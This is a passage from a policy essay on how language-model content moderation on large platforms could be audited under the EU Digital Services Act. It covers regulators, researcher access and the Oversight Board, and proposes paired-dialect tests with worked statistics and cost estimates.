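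The assessments contain some useful admissions. Platforms acknowledged that their systems for detecting discrimination have trouble with subtle content, such as posts in local dialects, according to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms*. Meta mentioned in its 2025 assessment that it had enforced its rules too heavily in late 2024 and then reversed course, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms report to EU regulators under DSA*. An auditor could follow up on either admission by measuring the errors.

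### The Commission and national regulators

The Commission supervises the largest platforms together with national regulators, who handle most of the enforcement against smaller ones. The Commission can demand information, open investigations and impose fines. Under Article 40, large platforms must explain to regulators how their algorithms work and how they test them. For a language model, this could include the policy prompt, the refusal rate and the results for each dialect.

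By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the DSA, and 15 had led to investigations, according to KPMG. Only three of those investigations had ended, two with binding promises and one with a fine. Most of the requests concerned risk assessments, recommendations, advertising and minors.

The European Commission has shown that it can detect misses on a large scale. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram received billions of views in the EU. It also criticises Meta's risk assessments for not properly examining common tactics, such as fake videos of public figures recommending investments, even though the risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest these findings.

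The Commission's proposed remedies included advertiser verification, better scam-detection tools and more training for human reviewers, all of which could reduce misses. In its press release, the Commission didn't suggest measuring how many honest advertisers the stricter checks would block. Its November agreement with Meta on appeals should help people whose posts are wrongly removed, but it has not published a comparable investigation into how often Meta's models remove harmless posts.

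A regulator is part of a government, which has its own views about what people should say. Partly for that reason, York and McSherry of EFF advised lawmakers in July 2026 not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, or to dictate technical choices that favour or suppress particular views. A duty to measure and publish both kinds of error would be consistent with that advice, because it wouldn't specify which lawful posts a platform must remove.

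### Researchers with and without access

Under Article 40, researchers can ask a platform for data that is already public, such as posts and their like and comment counts. They can also apply to a national regulator for internal data, which the regulator then requests from the platform.

Public data is better for finding misses than for finding wrongful removals. A researcher can sample visible posts and look for threats, but a removed post is no longer there to examine. The researcher could collect posts as they appear and check later which are gone, but authors may have deleted some of those themselves.

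The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to Slaughter and May's *TikTok and Meta found to have breached DSA*. KPMG found no negative audit opinions on Article 40, but it attributes the auditors' limited confidence partly to limited testing and open investigations, so the lack of negative opinions is weak evidence that researchers have adequate access.

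Researchers could answer most of the open questions about language models with internal data if they obtained removed posts, a random sample of untouched ones, and the logs. But the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, and a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. A study of errors in Moroccan Arabic among French users should qualify, but a study of Swahili posts in Kenya would be much harder to justify under a European law, even if the same model moderates both languages.

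Researchers can also test models without anyone's permission. AI Watchman detects changes in refusals this way, and Chance and Chang used the same approach for reclaimed slurs. These tests are independent and easy to repeat, but they use the public version of a model with the researchers' own prompt. Meta's system may have a different prompt, extra training and a filter in front of it.

Testing the live platform avoids this problem. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated users, which are automated accounts that behave in a planned way while researchers record how the platform responds. For moderation, a team could publish harmless posts in two dialects and see which ones are removed. Testing for misses is riskier, because the team would have to publish real abuse. The investigators who submitted hateful advertisements to Meta in India used its approval process to find misses without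 showing the advertisements to the public, but ordinary posts don't go through an approval stage.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board may already have seen more of Meta's new system than any other outsider. The report it announced on October 1, 2026 will draw on this confidential access and offer guidance to all companies.

The Oversight Board invited public comments on six subjects:

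- how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers
- how to route posts between systems and pass them on to people
- how to let models use context without introducing bias or invented material
- how models perform in low-resource languages and on images, video and audio
- what to tell users about automated decisions, appeals and reviews
- how to test and audit the systems

These are the right subjects, but no findings had appeared by early December. The announcement doesn't say whether the Board can see Meta's policy prompts, logs or error rates, or can only watch a demonstration.

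Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it gave $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust makes it hard for Meta to punish the Board for a particular decision. But the Board will eventually need more money, and Meta is the obvious source. Meta can also reject the Board's broader recommendations.

For this project, access matters more than funding. Meta decides what the Board can see, and confidentiality may limit what it can publish. A report written as guidance for the whole industry might contain no error rates. The Oversight Board's earlier *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* sets a useful standard for judging the new report, because it calls for rigorous, continual evaluation of how automated systems perform for the users most at risk. The new report will be a real check if it includes separate results for those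 users or explains why Meta would not allow them. General advice, however sensible, would be less useful.

Some respondents want stricter enforcement. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that fights online antisemitism, told the Board that hateful posts often escape moderation by using coded language, jokes and disclaimers. Its examples include an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. "Juice" sounds like "Jews", so the emoji replaces a word that a filter might catch. CyberWell also worries about hate in comments, usernames and audio, and about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate.

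Writing before the Board asked for comments, York and McSherry worried more about wrongful removals, particularly of Palestinian and LGBTQ content. EFF recommends using automation to assist human moderators, not replace them, and having people decide appeals. It also wants companies to disclose when they use automation, publish assessments of its effects on human rights, and regularly audit their systems for bias, with special attention to low-resource languages, marginalised groups and conflict zones. The same standards would apply to outside vendors, which matters for platforms that rent a model.

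CyberWell and EFF would probably disagree about many posts, but an audit that measured wrongful removals and misses would serve them both. A stricter threshold might please CyberWell and alarm EFF, but neither can currently find out how many of each error it would produce. One weakness of EFF's proposal is that it asks companies to audit their own systems without requiring an outsider to check the results.

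### What an adequate audit would need

In a policy brief on AI moderation, Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar argue that the law should require audits based on independence, access, publicity and resources. Each existing checker lacks at least one of these. Paid auditors have access but depend on the platform for their fees. Outside researchers are independent but have little access. The Board has access but may not be able to write about what it sees. The Commission comes closest to meeting all four criteria, but it has many other duties and would need specialists in dozens of languages.

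An audit of a language model could work as follows:

1. **Draw the samples.** The auditor, not the company, picks random samples of removed posts and untouched ones. The company has to keep removed posts until the auditor has drawn the sample. To address CyberWell's concerns, the samples should include comments and usernames, and the auditor should compare large accounts with small ones.
2. **Label the posts.** Several people who know the language or dialect judge each post under the platform's own rule, without seeing the model's verdict. For posts about a particular community, some of them should belong to it. They should see the thread as well as the post.
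3. **Separate the results.** The auditor reports the false positive rate and the share of violations missed for each language and its main dialects. Precision can go alongside them but can't replace either.
4. **Account for refusals.** The auditor compares the number of posts the platform sent to the model with the number of verdicts, then traces what happened to the rest.
5. **Test paired posts.** The auditor runs harmless messages through the live system in two versions that differ only in dialect.
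6. **Repeat the tests.** The company reruns a fixed set of posts before it changes the model, the prompt or the threshold, and sends the auditor the results. A yearly audit can't keep up with these changes otherwise.

Random samples can't replace the paired posts. If a random sample shows that a model removes more harmless posts in one dialect, the company can argue that speakers of that dialect write about different subjects. Paired posts rule out this explanation because their content is the same.

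The calculation is also simple. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *a* the number in which the model removes only the dialect version, and *b* the number in which it removes only the standard version. Pairs with the same verdict twice don't affect the gap:

gap = (a − b) / n

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

Suppose the auditor tests 500 pairs, and the model removes only the African American English version in 30 and only the standard version in 10. The gap is 20 / 500, or 4 percentage points, and z is 20 / √40, or about 3.2. A value above 1.96 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the model is almost certainly reacting to the dialect. If the counts were 12 and 8, z would be 0.9, and the auditor would need more pairs. Native speakers should write the messages, since a mechanical conversion may produce sentences that nobody would say.

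The Commission could demand most of this under its existing powers. It could also solve the payment problem by choosing the auditors itself and funding them from the fee that large platforms already pay, though that might require a change in the law.

### Objections and replies

An audit that reads people's posts and sorts them by dialect could threaten their privacy. Auditors can avoid creating lists of users by race or sexuality by labeling posts rather than accounts, working on a secure system, and deleting the labels after publishing totals. The paired test needs no real users. Sampling private messages and closed groups is harder to justify, so an audit limited to public posts would leave some errors uncounted.

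Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. In the earlier example, about 1,700 removed posts were enough to estimate the share of mistaken removals. If three people labelled each post, at a minute per label, the work would take 85 hours. Repeating it in 30 languages and dialects would take 2,550 hours, or $76,500 at an assumed $30 an hour. Measuring misses would be far more expensive, since a random sample needed about 768,000 untouched posts. Labelling those the same way would cost about $1.2 million for one language and $35 million for 30. Sampling risky posts more heavily would reduce that cost, which is already small compared with the billions of dollars a year that Meta's move to language models would reportedly save. A small forum could not afford this, but it could still run a test with a few hundred paired posts.

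Companies might also train their models to pass the test. This is especially easy with a fixed set of posts, because the company sees every post it runs through its model. The auditor can keep a second set secret, mix it into ordinary traffic and replace it after each use. Fresh random samples of real posts are harder to prepare for, and a company would have to improve its moderation to improve its results on them.

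Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold some material from the public than to refuse an audit. Publishing a policy prompt could help spammers and abusers find gaps in it, but an auditor can read the prompt in confidence and publish only the error rates. A competitor or scammer could learn very little from those rates about how the model works. The DSA already lets platforms remove confidential information from the public version of an audit report, as long as regulators receive the full report and an explanation of what was removed.

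The hardest objection is that people disagree about what counts as a violation, especially with reclaimed slurs. Forcing every post into one of two categories would produce a precise but partly arbitrary figure, so it is more honest to report a range. Suppose the labellers review 1,000 removed posts and agree that 820 broke the rule and 120 did not, but disagree on the other 60. The share of wrongful removals is then between 12% and 18%, depending on how the disputed posts are counted. If the lowest possible figure for one dialect is higher than the highest possible figure for another, the disputed posts can't explain the gap.
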